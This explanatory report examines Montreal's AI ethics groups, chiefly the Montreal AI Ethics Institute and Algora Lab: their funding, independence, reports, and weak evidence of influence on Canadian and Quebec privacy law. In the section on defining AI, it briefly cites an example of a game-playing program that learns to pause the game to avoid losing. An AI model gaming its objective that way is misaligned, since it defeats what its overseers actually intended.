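# Montreal's civil-society AI ethics groups: the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Algora Lab and community initiatives

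## Which groups are these, and how independent are they of universities and companies?

The Canadian government has paid to build national centres of AI research in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Much of Montreal's AI research takes place in or around Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. Several smaller groups in the city try to give the public a say in how governments and companies use AI. One is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded in 2018 to teach the public about AI ethics. Another is Algora Lab, which the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac founded in 2019 and which runs public deliberations on AI. Algora Lab is attached to the Université de Montréal and Mila, although people often list it alongside MAIEI as an independent group.

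Mila grew out of a research lab that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in 1993. Mila says it expanded in 2017 through a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, working closely with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal, and became a non-profit in 2018. It has more than 1,500 researchers and 150 industrial partners, according to Canada's Top 40 Under 40's *Advisory Board* page. Mila (2026) announced $36 million in funding from the Quebec government in February 2026, and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a federal funding agreement with Mila that runs to 2026-27.

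The city's best-known statement on AI ethics, the 2018 Montréal Declaration, also came from the universities. This set of principles for responsible AI was a Université de Montréal project that drew on public workshops. Dilhac started the drafting process in 2017 and chaired its scientific committee. Mila says it was the university's partner in creating the text. MAIEI contributed as an outsider, commenting on the draft and later signing the finished text. Gupta's entry in the list of signatory organizations describes MAIEI as a non-profit.

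A civil-society group acts for a public purpose and is not part of a government, company or university. The distinction matters in Montreal because so much of the money for AI has gone to companies and universities. The Logic's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* reported that Ana Brandusescu, a researcher at McGill, examined $1.1 billion in federal AI funding over 13 years and found that most of it went to companies and to academic projects closely linked to industry. A group that depends on the same funding, or whose leaders work for the same institutions, has more to lose by criticising them.

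A group's legal form alone is a poor guide to its independence, since Mila and MAIEI are both non-profits. It also helps to ask who funds the group, who employs its leaders, and who could overrule them.

| | MAIEI | Algora Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit organisation | Laboratory attached to the Université de Montréal and Mila |
| Who pays | Donors, paying subscribers and corporate sponsors, in unknown proportions | No separate accounts found; project partners include CIFAR and Obvia |
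| Who employs the leaders | Outside employers, at various times Microsoft, Boston Consulting Group and McGill | Université de Montréal |
| Who can overrule them | No outside body, as far as its published rules show | The university, and possibly Mila |

### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) describes itself on its *About* page as an "international non-profit", and its *Our Contributions Policy* (2020) refers to its duties as a registered Canadian non-profit. Web searches turn up no register entry and no published accounts. This is weak evidence about MAIEI's legal status, because search engines cover such registers badly. The federal tax agency publishes the annual returns of registered charities, but a Canadian non-profit does not have to be one. Without accounts, however, a reader cannot tell whether companies supply a twentieth of MAIEI's income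 or most of it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) makes at least its kinds of income public. It takes donations, sells paid newsletter subscriptions, and accepts corporate sponsorship and sponsored content. It tells prospective donors that donations help pay for staff and software. MAIEI presents this mix as the ethical choice because, with sponsors and donors, it doesn't need to chase clicks or sell its readers' data. This is a fair point about advertising, but sponsored content makes MAIEI dependent on sponsors.

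MAIEI's contributions policy is meant to limit that dependence. It gives funders no control over programmes, events or publications, and requires every funding agreement to reflect this. MAIEI will not take money to lobby for specific legislation anywhere. It prefers gifts without conditions, but accepts money for a particular project if the terms fit its mission and are not too restrictive. It generally names donors of $10,000 or more, unless they ask to remain anonymous.

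These rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot check how well they work. MAIEI's co-directors and its lawyers approve each agreement, so the people who need the money also judge whether a gift is acceptable. The anonymity clause could also allow a large corporate donor to remain unnamed.

MAIEI's founders had paid jobs elsewhere. Gupta's profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists him as an AI ethics researcher at McGill from 2017 and a machine learning engineer at Microsoft from 2018, the year MAIEI began. He also sat on an internal responsible AI board at Microsoft. The Council of Canadian Academies' profile *Abhishek Gupta* (2021) still listed him as a Microsoft engineer in May 2021. He later became director for responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, where he advised clients on their AI programmes. He held that post and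 led MAIEI until he died in September 2024, according to MAIEI's *In Memoriam* (2024).

Butalid worked at McGill when the two men founded MAIEI. McGill University's *Montreal puts stake in ground for ethical AI* (2019) gives his title as associate director of the Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship, which helps students and staff start companies. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025), he recounts that he then built a venture-backed startup in digital assets and risk management, and returned to lead MAIEI in 2024.

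For most of MAIEI's history, its head worked for a firm that sold AI or advice about AI. That was a conflict of interest, even if it never affected what MAIEI published, and there is no sign that Microsoft or Boston Consulting Group directed its work. Outside salaries may even have helped, since a founder with a job elsewhere has less need to please donors. A co-director of a Purdue University lab that works with MAIEI, who had a similar job at the bank JPMorgan Chase, wrote in the same volume that these were "complex positions for ethicists to inhabit".

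MAIEI also has institutional ties to industry. It lists four partners: a consortium on AI safety at the US standards agency NIST, the Partnership on AI, the LF AI & Data Foundation and the AI Alliance. IBM and Meta lead the AI Alliance, which has more than 50 founding members (Dartmouth, 2023). MAIEI announced that it had joined the alliance just after co-hosting a launch event in Toronto with IBM, Meta and the software company ServiceNow (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2024). Butalid gave the opening remarks, and the speakers included one of Meta's policy strategists.

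Membership in the AI Alliance gives IBM and Meta no vote inside MAIEI. But in its announcement, MAIEI went further than membership required by describing itself as "aligned with the AI Alliance" and committing to AI safety through "open innovation". How openly companies should release their AI models is a disputed policy question, and IBM and Meta had a commercial interest in the answer, so readers of MAIEI's work on that question should know about the tie.

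The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) has, however, been willing to examine Mila, the most powerful AI institution in its city. In June 2020 it published an analysis of the contact-tracing app that Mila had designed for the COVID-19 pandemic. Both organizations are partners of the Partnership on AI, but Mila does not employ MAIEI's leaders and has no visible authority over them. On the available evidence, MAIEI meets the definition of a civil-society group. Its independence from universities is fairly clear today, although both founders had McGill posts at the start. Its independence from companies is harder to establish without financial accounts.

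### Algora Lab

Algora Lab does not meet the same definition because of its legal form. The website of the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI (2023) describes it as "an interdisciplinary laboratory attached to the Université de Montréal (UdeM) and Mila". Mila's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* profile lists the lab's founder as an associate professor of philosophy at the university and an associate academic member of Mila. Outside directories can be less careful. AI Ecosystem's *Algora Lab Think Tanks* entry, for example, files the lab under think tanks but calls it an academic laboratory in the first line.

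The lab seems to have no website or accounts of its own, so its budget is even harder to determine than MAIEI's. Some of its support can be traced through Dilhac and joint projects. Dilhac held a research chair in AI ethics from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, from 2019 to 2024. The lab wrote its guide for public deliberations with Obvia, a Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI, according to Obvia's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page. CIFAR was also a partner in the guide, and Dilhac is co-director of deliberation at Obvia.

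The university employs Algora Lab's director, and the lab also depends on its place at Mila. Mila's *Board of Directors* page lists 11 people, seven with university posts and four from companies, including the heads of an insurer and a startup. None represents a civil-society group. The board has little reason to interfere with one laboratory's workshops, and academic freedom protects what a professor publishes. But if Algora Lab held a public deliberation on whether Mila should take money from industry, it would be doing so as part of Mila, whereas MAIEI would not.

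The reason to consider Algora Lab alongside civil-society groups is the work it does. Most university labs study the public or publish for other academics. Algora Lab brings members of the public together to discuss AI and passes on what they propose. In 2020 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, consulted on a draft recommendation on AI ethics in three ways: an online survey, national and regional meetings of interested parties, and a deliberation open to citizens. It gave the deliberation to Algora Lab, as Noiseau, Lanteigne, Echaiz and colleagues (2021), in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA*, recount. (Dilhac is one of the authors, so this is the lab's own account.)

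The lab's position brings access that an outside group would struggle to get. Mila's profile lists Dilhac as a member of the Canadian government's advisory council on AI and as co-chair of its working group on public awareness. The working group held public deliberations and produced a report that the Government of Canada (2022) published. This access makes it more likely that someone in government reads what the participants propose. It also makes the lab's influence harder to interpret, because an idea from a workshop could have reached federal policy through the public's report or through a professor who was already advising the government.

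### Other groups in the city

Rights groups treat AI mainly as a question of privacy, equality and civil liberties. Youth groups try to involve the people who will live longest with today's decisions. Labour groups bargain over AI at work, as ACTRA Montreal does for film and television performers. One of its officers contributed to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*. AI safety groups work on preventing severe harm from advanced systems. One of them, Bengio's non-profit LawZero, has Mila's chief executive on its board. Community initiatives such as the AI4Good Lab offer training and events. In 2026, Mila's *AI4Good Lab* page sought sponsors for the lab at $1,000 per symbolic seat.

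### How to grade a claim of influence

Groups like these tend to describe their effect on policy generously. Gupta's profile at The Conversation credits MAIEI's community with "significant contributions" to, among other things, the Montréal Declaration, Scotland's AI strategy and amendments to PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. A contribution could be anything from an email to a clause in a statute. Four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest, help to separate the cases:

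1. Invited: officials asked the group to comment, or held a consultation that it answered.
2. Cited: an official document or a responsible official names the group or its submission.
3. Adopted: the final law or policy contains something the group had proposed.
4. Caused: there is evidence that the measure would have been different without the group.

An invitation to comment proves very little, especially when anyone may reply. In Volume 7, Butalid himself complains about governance processes "designed to look participatory" and about 30-day consultations in which civil-society groups volunteer their time while companies send paid policy teams. A citation shows that someone noticed a group's submission, but the group may be just one name in a list of a hundred respondents.

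The hardest step is showing that a group caused officials to adopt what it asked for, because several groups often ask for the same thing and officials may have planned it before any of them wrote in. Good evidence would be a draft that changed after a submission arrived, in wording that only that submission used, or a statement from the drafter about what changed and why. Dilhac partly provided such a statement when he told Akif (2019), in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, that MAIEI's report on the draft Montréal Declaration had "no doubt contributed to its success". He was in a position to know, so his word is worth more than MAIEI's own, but he named no principle that the report had altered, so the remark counts only as a citation.

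## What does the Montreal AI Ethics Institute do, and what do its reports contain?

MAIEI began as a discussion group and is now mainly a publisher. It sends a newsletter, runs a website of articles and research summaries, and has produced eight volumes of its State of AI Ethics Report.

### From meetups to an institute

Gupta started hosting AI ethics meetups in Montreal in 2017, two years after he finished a computer science degree at McGill. At every meetup, people discussed the reading they had been assigned beforehand in small groups, then came back together to share their conclusions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which launched in May 2018, describes these conversations as its foundation.

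At ordinary public meetings on technical subjects, a few experts tend to do most of the talking. Required reading helps because a newcomer who knows the text can challenge an engineer on it, and small groups give quieter people a turn. But the reading also discourages people who are short of time. In its obituary of Gupta, MAIEI says the meetups made AI ethics accessible to people of any background, but it doesn't say who came.

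When the pandemic began, Gupta moved the meetups online, which let people in other countries join. MAIEI became much less local, and it stayed that way when Butalid took over after Gupta's death.

Gupta believed that people without technical training could follow AI research if someone explained it in plain language. He often summarised papers himself, and he invited researchers to present their work on MAIEI's blog. Butalid has a more political idea of AI literacy. In Volume 7 of MAIEI's report, he calls it "civic competence", which means being able to read a governance framework, and knowing when officials are making a policy and how to be heard. He cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI literacy.

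Tania Duarte, of the British group We and AI, makes a related argument in the same volume. She describes a review for the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, that started from a list of 68,000 articles on AI literacy. The reviewers found that existing frameworks concentrate on how the technology works, with much less on its effects on people. Duarte wants people to feel confident judging whether anyone should use AI for a given task at all.

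Research summaries only partly meet these goals. Someone could read fifty summaries of papers on facial recognition and still not know that a parliamentary committee was taking submissions on it.

### The newsletter and the website

The newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, came out weekly in 2021, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 5* (2021). It now appears every two weeks and had more than 20,000 subscribers by November 2025. Subscriber numbers are a weak measure of public education because they don't measure how many people read an issue or what they learned from it.

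The website hosts the research summaries, an AI Ethics Living Dictionary and several columns. The best documented column is AI Policy Corner, which MAIEI launched in March 2025 with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University. Purdue students write most of the articles, working from AGORA, a database of AI laws, standards and other policy documents that the lab runs with Georgetown University. Students label each document according to a fixed codebook, and two researchers check every entry. One student then usually writes the article, and a second person reviews it.

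The column had published more than 15 articles by November 2025. It is more methodical than most commentary on AI policy, and it trains the students as well as informing readers. It has little to do with Montreal, though. In Volume 7, the Purdue lab's co-director gives Colorado, Texas, New York, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Turkey and Kenya, but not Canada, as examples of places the column has covered.

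### Volumes 1 to 6: a digest of research and news

*The State of AI Ethics Report* is the largest publication of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI). The details below come mainly from MAIEI's web page of the same name (2022), which MAIEI has since updated to include the newer volumes.

| Volume | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Developments from March to June 2020, including disinformation, jobs, bias and law |
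| 2 | October 2020 | Developments since July 2020, with pieces by outside experts |
| 3 | January 2021 | Research and news under eight themes, plus a 20-page essay on Google's treatment of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru |
| 4 | April 2021 | Four themes, plus a historian's essay on the unscientific past of facial analysis |
| 5 | July 2021 | Creativity, the environment and geopolitics |
| 6 | February 2022 | Nearly 300 pages in nine chapters |
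| 7 | November 2025 | 48 essays by 58 contributors |
| 8 | November 2026 | 62 contributions by 91 people |

In the first six volumes, MAIEI's team mostly summarized recent research papers and news reports, sorted them by theme, and added a few original pieces by invited experts. MAIEI promoted Volume 6 as a way to save readers "hundreds of hours".

Volume 5 is a good example of the mixture. It opens with a note from Gupta and a section called "What we're thinking", which MAIEI added because readers had asked for its own views. Summaries of research and reporting follow, grouped under the three themes. A chapter called "Outside the Boxes" collects material that doesn't fit elsewhere, and short profiles introduce scholars and activists from around the world. Five outside authors also contributed an essay on race and technology.

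MAIEI introduced Volume 1 as a selection of developments "that caught our attention". That description is accurate, since these volumes are closer to a well-informed reading list than to a systematic review of the field.

MAIEI says it publishes the report annually and calls it a "historical record". Five volumes came out in the first 14 months, but none appeared between February 2022 and November 2025. That gap includes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and all of Parliament's work on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a law specifically on AI. The government introduced AIDA in 2022, and the bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

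### Volume 7: essays by practitioners

When the report returned with Volume 7, it had become a collection of short essays by people who work on AI or deal with its effects. The change made sense, because by 2025 a union negotiator's account of a contract was harder to find than a summary of a paper, which anyone could get from a chatbot. MAIEI produced the volume with Kairoi, an organisation that one of the three editors, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, represented.

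The volume has 17 chapters, according to a press release from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their subjects include global governance, surveillance, health care, education, the arts and military AI. Most of the essays are about a thousand words or less. The total of 48 includes three introductory pieces and one entry, in the chapter on organisations, that has only a heading and placeholder text in the web version.

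In one of several essays about Canada, Anna Sikorski of ACTRA Montreal and Kent Sikstrom of ACTRA National describe the first AI rules in two of the performers' union's collective agreements, both from 2025. A producer who wants to make a digital replica of a performer must get the performer's consent, keep the data secure and pay for every use, including the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The agreements also cover "synthetic performers", characters that a producer generates with AI.

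Sikorski and Sikstrom acknowledge that ACTRA failed to win better wording than SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, had obtained after its 2023 strike. Producers refused to go beyond what they regarded as the industry standard. The agreements also don't protect anyone who works outside a union contract, which is why ACTRA has been lobbying the federal government since 2021.

Linda Solomon Wood, the founder of the news outlet *Canada's National Observer*, writes about an AI-assisted campaign aimed at town councils. The journalist Rory White built a tool to search transcripts of council meetings on YouTube, which showed that councillors thousands of kilometres apart were using identical sentences. The sentences came from KICLEI, a group that opposes local climate policies and whose name imitates that of ICLEI, an established network of local governments working on sustainability. KICLEI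 used a chatbot to produce letters for councillors that seemed to come from an environmental organisation.

In June 2025 a councillor in Cochrane, Alberta, used KICLEI's words to argue for abandoning the town's 20-year climate commitment, and the motion nearly passed. Thorold, Ontario, voted to leave a national climate programme. The matching sentences are strong evidence that KICLEI's material reached councillors and that some of them repeated it, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's vote, since a councillor who already disliked the programme would have welcomed a ready-made speech.

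An essay by the lawyer Jake Wildman-Sisk discusses a joint investigation of Clearview AI by the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy commissioners. Clearview had built a facial recognition tool from more than three billion images it copied from public websites. The commissioners rejected its argument that it needed no consent because the images were already public.

Courts in British Columbia and Alberta upheld the commissioners' conclusions, but the Alberta court also found that the province's definition of "publicly available" information violated freedom of expression. Wildman-Sisk concludes that companies may sometimes be able to collect social media images for AI without consent, and that the rules may now differ between provinces.

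### Is AI governance about power?

In his foreword to Volume 7, Butalid writes that AI governance is "at its core, about power". This claim is more useful if it means that the outcome depends mostly on who has the stronger bargaining position, and less on technical skill, evidence or good management. If power means any ability to affect what happens, the claim is true of all governance and therefore not very informative.

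ACTRA's experience fits this version well. Both sides understood the technology, and the performers got roughly what their bargaining strength allowed. Blair Attard-Frost, of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, offers another case that fits, an American Civil Liberties Union campaign that has led to bans or community oversight of police surveillance technology in 26 US jurisdictions without help from federal law. Organised residents got results that expert advice alone probably would not have produced.

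Butalid's own essay on "AI sovereignty" is more mixed. He defines sovereignty as a country's ability to set conditions for AI systems, check that suppliers meet them, and leave when they don't. To show how weak Canada's position is, he points out that Microsoft's market value ($3.85 trillion) is greater than Canada's GDP ($2.24 trillion). But market value is the worth of a company's shares at one moment, while GDP is what a country produces in a year, so comparing them does little to predict who would win a negotiation. His better evidence is that Canadian hospitals, banks and federal offices run on American software, because a customer that cannot easily leave has less bargaining power.

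Other essays fit the claim poorly. Jennifer Laplante, who works on AI for the Government of Nova Scotia, describes a government that has plenty of formal authority but still struggles to use AI. Its departments built their computer systems separately over many years, the data needs cleaning, and successful pilot projects stall because nobody has budgeted to continue them. Giving residents more say might help the government choose better projects, but it wouldn't connect the departments' separate systems.

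Adnan Akbar, of the company tekniti.ai, discusses a model at Britain's Open University that predicts which students are likely to fail. Developers first tried to make it fair by removing ethnicity from the data. The model was then less accurate for Black students and more likely to wrongly flag them. Setting a different threshold for each group raised accuracy for Black students from 61.4% to 64.2% but also produced many more false alarms overall.

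Akbar thinks it mattered more how the university used the predictions. In a trial, tutors made supportive phone calls to students whom the model had flagged. Pass rates rose by 32.1% for Black students and 16.5% for white students. Akbar gives no sample sizes, and only 4.2% of the students in the modelling study were Black, so the figure for Black students may be imprecise. The university was in charge throughout, and the benefit came from using the predictions sensibly, without any shift in power. Akbar does, however, want community leaders to have a say in decisions.

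Butalid's claim therefore applies best where people want different things, as performers and producers do, and less well where they broadly agree on the goal but struggle to reach it. Volume 7 has more essays about conflicting goals, partly because its editors sought community-centred responses to AI, so the claim looks more general than it is.

### Volume 8: "Power, Fracture, Resistance"

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors* (2026), published in May, outlined 18 chapters and suggested three topics for each. The editors had put power in the volume's title before any essays were written. Anyone could propose a piece. The editors wanted every contribution to deal with something specific that had happened in 2026, and they ruled out articles that could have been written in 2023. Successful applicants would hear by July 10, first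 drafts were due on August 31, and the volume came out on November 10.

The theme was fixed in advance, so people who saw AI mainly as a struggle over power had more reason to apply. If most of the essays support the theme, that is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

The editors invited contributors to change the outline, and they seem to have been open to changes. The chapter list in AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026) omits the planned chapters "Oil, War, and the AI Economy" and "Democracy Under Algorithmic Pressure", though disinformation remains among the subjects. A chapter on participation, covering "clauses, assemblies, and assessments", now comes near the front. "Labour Justice in a Contracting Economy" has become a chapter about AI at work and how workers bargain over it. The education chapter, planned around a "backlash", is now about "detection, fatigue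 and curiosity". The new headings are more concrete and a little less gloomy. The chapters on surveillance, military AI, AI agents and the body kept their planned subjects.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026) has a broader range of contributors than Volume 7. They include Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang; Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI; two members of the film workers' union IATSE 891; and researchers from the Citizen Lab, the Canadian Teachers' Federation and the University of Pretoria. The report consists of short, separate essays, and one of its four opening pieces is called "What Holds: Building a Shared Evidence Base".

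### How far to trust the reports

Both recent volumes are useful as collections of first-hand accounts, but they are not surveys and cannot show how common a problem is. Contributors choose to apply or accept an invitation, and the editors choose among them. Writing a draft over the summer is easier for a salaried researcher than for a warehouse worker, even when the subject is warehouse work. Volume 7's editors say that some regions "remain underrepresented". None of the institutions listed for its contributors is in Latin America, while Volume 8 has at least two contributors in Brazil.

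The essays also need checking individually. In Volume 7, Butalid cites an MIT report as finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. Tariq Khan, who works for a London borough council, cites MIT for the claim that 95% of companies have tried generative AI and only 5% have seen measurable gains. These figures aren't equivalent, because a company can run many pilots. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2026) warns readers of Volume 8 that the views are the contributors' own and that it does not guarantee the volume's accuracy or completeness.

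Much of the published attention to the reports comes from MAIEI or people close to it. AIhub's article is a release notice that quotes Butalid at length. Kei Baritugo, MAIEI's marketing director, co-wrote an article about Volume 7 for the website Innovating Canada. The Purdue lab's co-director ranks the report and the newsletter among the most important contributions to AI ethics, but is also MAIEI's partner on AI Policy Corner. MAIEI mentions hundreds of academic citations, but these are for all of Gupta's writing. None of this is an independent assessment of the reports' quality.

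### How much of the work is about Montreal, or in French?

Several essays in Volume 7 are about Canada. Besides those above, one by Ryan Burns and Eliot Tretter examines automation in Alberta's oil sands, where employment in the Wood Buffalo region fell 11.3% between 2018 and 2024 while oil and gas production rose to a record. Denise Williams, a former head of the First Nations Technology Council, explains how First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession apply to data that AI systems use.

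*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 7)*, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives Montreal much less attention. Apart from the institute's own staff, its contributor list has three people from McGill and one from ACTRA Montreal. Their essays cover regional blocs' responses to the US and China, the vocabulary of AI ethics, dissent among public servants, and the performers' agreements, and none is mainly about the city. One of the few local details comes from the student group Encode Canada, which reports that advanced classes in McGill's French department encourage students to have AI point out their mistakes without correcting them.

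Volume 8 has stronger local ties than Volume 7. Eleven of its 91 contributors are at Quebec universities, ten of them in Montreal. Four of these contributors work or study at French-language institutions, three at the Université de Montréal and one at Université Laval. Volume 7 had no contributors from French-language universities.

MAIEI nevertheless publishes mainly in English. All eight volumes have English titles, and the website's menu offers no French version. French is Quebec's official language and most Quebecers' first language. An English newsletter can reach readers abroad, but it is a poor way to teach the public about AI in much of Montreal.

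## Has the Montreal AI Ethics Institute changed policy in Quebec or Canada?

There is no good evidence that MAIEI has changed a law or government policy in Quebec or Canada. Officials have asked for its advice, and some of their later recommendations resemble it. But many other people were giving the same advice, and the federal bills that might have turned it into law never passed.

### How a workshop became a submission

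In January 2020 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator, asked for comments on eleven proposals for adapting PIPEDA to AI. The OPC cannot change the law, so it was deciding what to recommend to the government and Parliament.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada invited MAIEI to a closed roundtable in February and asked it for written comments. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) gives a short answer, a list of recommendations and a longer explanation for each proposal. MAIEI also ran workshops for Montrealers, and the participants' comments are in an appendix that takes up 17 of the 78 pages of MAIEI's reply. MAIEI published the reply in French as well, which is unusual for it.

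According to MAIEI's *Public Consultations* page, the institute used the same method abroad in 2020, holding public workshops before it replied to the Scottish government, the European Commission and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

Putting the public's comments in an appendix means nobody can mistake the staff's opinions for the participants'. But a busy official could read only the first 60 pages and miss them. The layout also doesn't show whether a participant ever changed a recommendation. Some of the reasoning clearly came from the staff. The answer on how to define AI includes a long extract from a law journal article about banking that Snyder Caron had published the year before.

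The same answer does draw on MAIEI's experience with the public. Snyder Caron and Gupta describe three common fears about AI, all about being powerless. People worry that AI itself will judge or harm them, that other people will use it to control their access to important services, and that they won't be able to adapt in time. MAIEI therefore thought that mentioning AI explicitly in privacy law, for example in a preamble, would reassure people, even if the law's protections were broader.

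### Should privacy law define AI?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) opened its *Consultation on the OPC's Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) with a proposal to define AI in PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, so that some rules could apply only to AI. PIPEDA is "technologically neutral", meaning that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses. The OPC asked whether to keep it that way and, if not, how the law should define AI.

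MAIEI advised keeping the general law neutral and putting rules about particular technologies into regulations, which a government can update faster than a statute. It gave several reasons for not defining AI:

- People stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, as happened with predictive typing on phones.
- An algorithm does little harm until someone connects it to a database, a camera or some other tool, so the law should be concerned with the connections.
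- Existing definitions are unsatisfactory. The OPC had quoted one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives". MAIEI objected that a system can develop sub-goals of its own. A program that has been told not to lose a game, for example, might learn to pause it just before losing.

The point about connections suits a privacy law, which is about the use of personal data. The game example is weaker, because "don't lose" is still a human-defined objective. It shows that people can choose objectives badly, which a better definition of AI wouldn't fix.

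MAIEI suggested that if the law did need a definition, it should define "systems" as networks of software, databases and other tools, whether or not they were automated. It also wanted lawyers and engineers to draft the regulations together, in a form that software could enforce.

In November 2020, *A Regulatory Framework for AI*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), recommended keeping PIPEDA neutral. The law would define automated decision-making rather than AI, and give people specific protections against it. This matches MAIEI's main advice, a position the OPC had not committed to in January.

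However, the OPC received 86 submissions, and most of the feedback opposed a definition of AI, according to *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report* (Cofone, 2020). Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill, wrote the report at the OPC's invitation. He also noted that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor Quebec's privacy bill defined AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, told the OPC that any definition should emphasise the technology's effects over its technical workings. The OPC's final position is at least as close to the AI Now Institute's view as to MAIEI's.

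In its short reply, MAIEI supports a neutral general law, but in its comments it says that neutrality may be hard to maintain and that separate laws for each industry would give "more meaningful control". Advice this broad is likely to match part of whatever a regulator decides. MAIEI's more distinctive idea, regulations that software could enforce, does not appear in the OPC's recommendations on automated decisions.

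### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

The OPC changed its mind more visibly about automated decisions, such as when a computer rejects a loan application. In January, following the GDPR, it proposed a right to object to them and a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with some exceptions. It also proposed a right to an explanation of the reasoning behind any automated processing of a person's data and of the consequences for that person.

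By November the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted to drop words like "solely", because a company could avoid the rules by adding a token human. It kept the right to an explanation and said companies should not be able to refuse one by citing trade secrets. It also recommended a right to contest a decision, alongside the existing right to withdraw consent. Withdrawing consent is all or nothing, but someone who contests a loan decision can still get the loan.

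However, the OPC gives its own reasons for dropping "solely" and doesn't credit MAIEI or any other respondent. The right to an explanation wasn't new either, since the federal industry department had proposed before the consultation began that companies tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind the important ones.

The closest thing to a citation is in Cofone's report, which credits the roundtables in Montreal and Toronto with the suggestion that the law should not be too prescriptive about how companies remove identifying details from data. MAIEI was probably at the Montreal meeting, but the credit goes to the participants as a group, and the suggestion is on a different subject. MAIEI's work with the OPC counts as "invited" on the four grades set out earlier (invited, cited, adopted, caused).

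### What happened to the federal bills

Even if MAIEI had persuaded the OPC, the OPC would still have had to persuade Parliament. The government introduced Bill C-11, which would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the same month the OPC published its recommendations, so the drafting must have been nearly complete by then. Cofone, Qarri and Wiener (2021) noted in *Updating Canada's Privacy Act for Artificial Intelligence* that the bill responded to the risks of AI. It included a right to an explanation of automated decisions but no right to contest them.

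C-11 died when the government called an election in 2021. Its successor, Bill C-27, combined a new version of the privacy act with AIDA and also failed. During the committee's study of C-27, the businessman Jim Balsillie asked for a right to "contest and object to AI", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The idea still had prominent supporters, but it had not become law.

PIPEDA remained the federal privacy law for businesses in November 2026, more than six years after MAIEI wrote its reply.

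### Quebec's Law 25

In April 2020, MAIEI replied to a consultation by the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), Quebec's privacy regulator. The provincial government introduced its privacy reform, Bill 64, that June, and the legislature passed it in September 2021 as Law 25. The law's rule on automated decisions by businesses took effect two years later.

The timing makes it doubtful that MAIEI shaped the bill as introduced. The regulator had only two months to read MAIEI's submission, form a view and get it into a government bill that officials were already drafting. MAIEI could still have influenced the amendments, since the legislature studied the bill for more than a year.

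There was also an obvious model for the rule on automated decisions, as a comparison with the GDPR shows.

| Law 25's rule for businesses | Nearest rule in the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing | Applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing |
| The business must tell the person by the time it announces the decision | The business must tell people about such decisions, usually when it collects their data |
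| On request, it must say what personal information it used, and give the reasons and main factors | It must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| It must tell a person who asks about the right to have that information corrected | People have a right to correct inaccurate data |
| The person must have a chance to comment to an employee who can review the decision | The person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision |

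Every part of Quebec's rule closely resembles something in the GDPR, the European law that had been in force since 2018. Even if MAIEI had asked for every part, that would be weak evidence of its influence, because the drafters could have taken them all from the GDPR. The main thing they left out is the GDPR's restriction on when a business may automate a significant decision at all.

MAIEI's advice to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), given a month before it wrote to the CAI, only partly matches Law 25. Like MAIEI, Quebec avoided defining AI. But MAIEI's suggested definition of "systems" included non-automated ones, while Law 25's rule covers only decisions in which no human takes part. If a bank's software recommends rejecting a loan and an employee approves it, the bank can argue that the rule doesn't apply. The OPC criticised Bill 64's use of "exclusively" for this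 reason in 2020, but the word stayed in the law.

MAIEI lists eight projects on its *Public Consultations* page, but not its reply to the CAI. This case also counts as "invited".

### The critique of Mila's contact-tracing app

MAIEI's 2020 analysis of COVI, Mila's proposed contact-tracing app, was different because no regulator had asked for it. Mila's white paper described an app that would use machine learning to estimate each user's risk and warn people that they might have caught COVID-19.

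The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says its critique examined how far the app's designers had considered diversity, questioned their assumptions about how people would use the app and how useful it would be, and listed unanswered questions about transparency, accountability and security.

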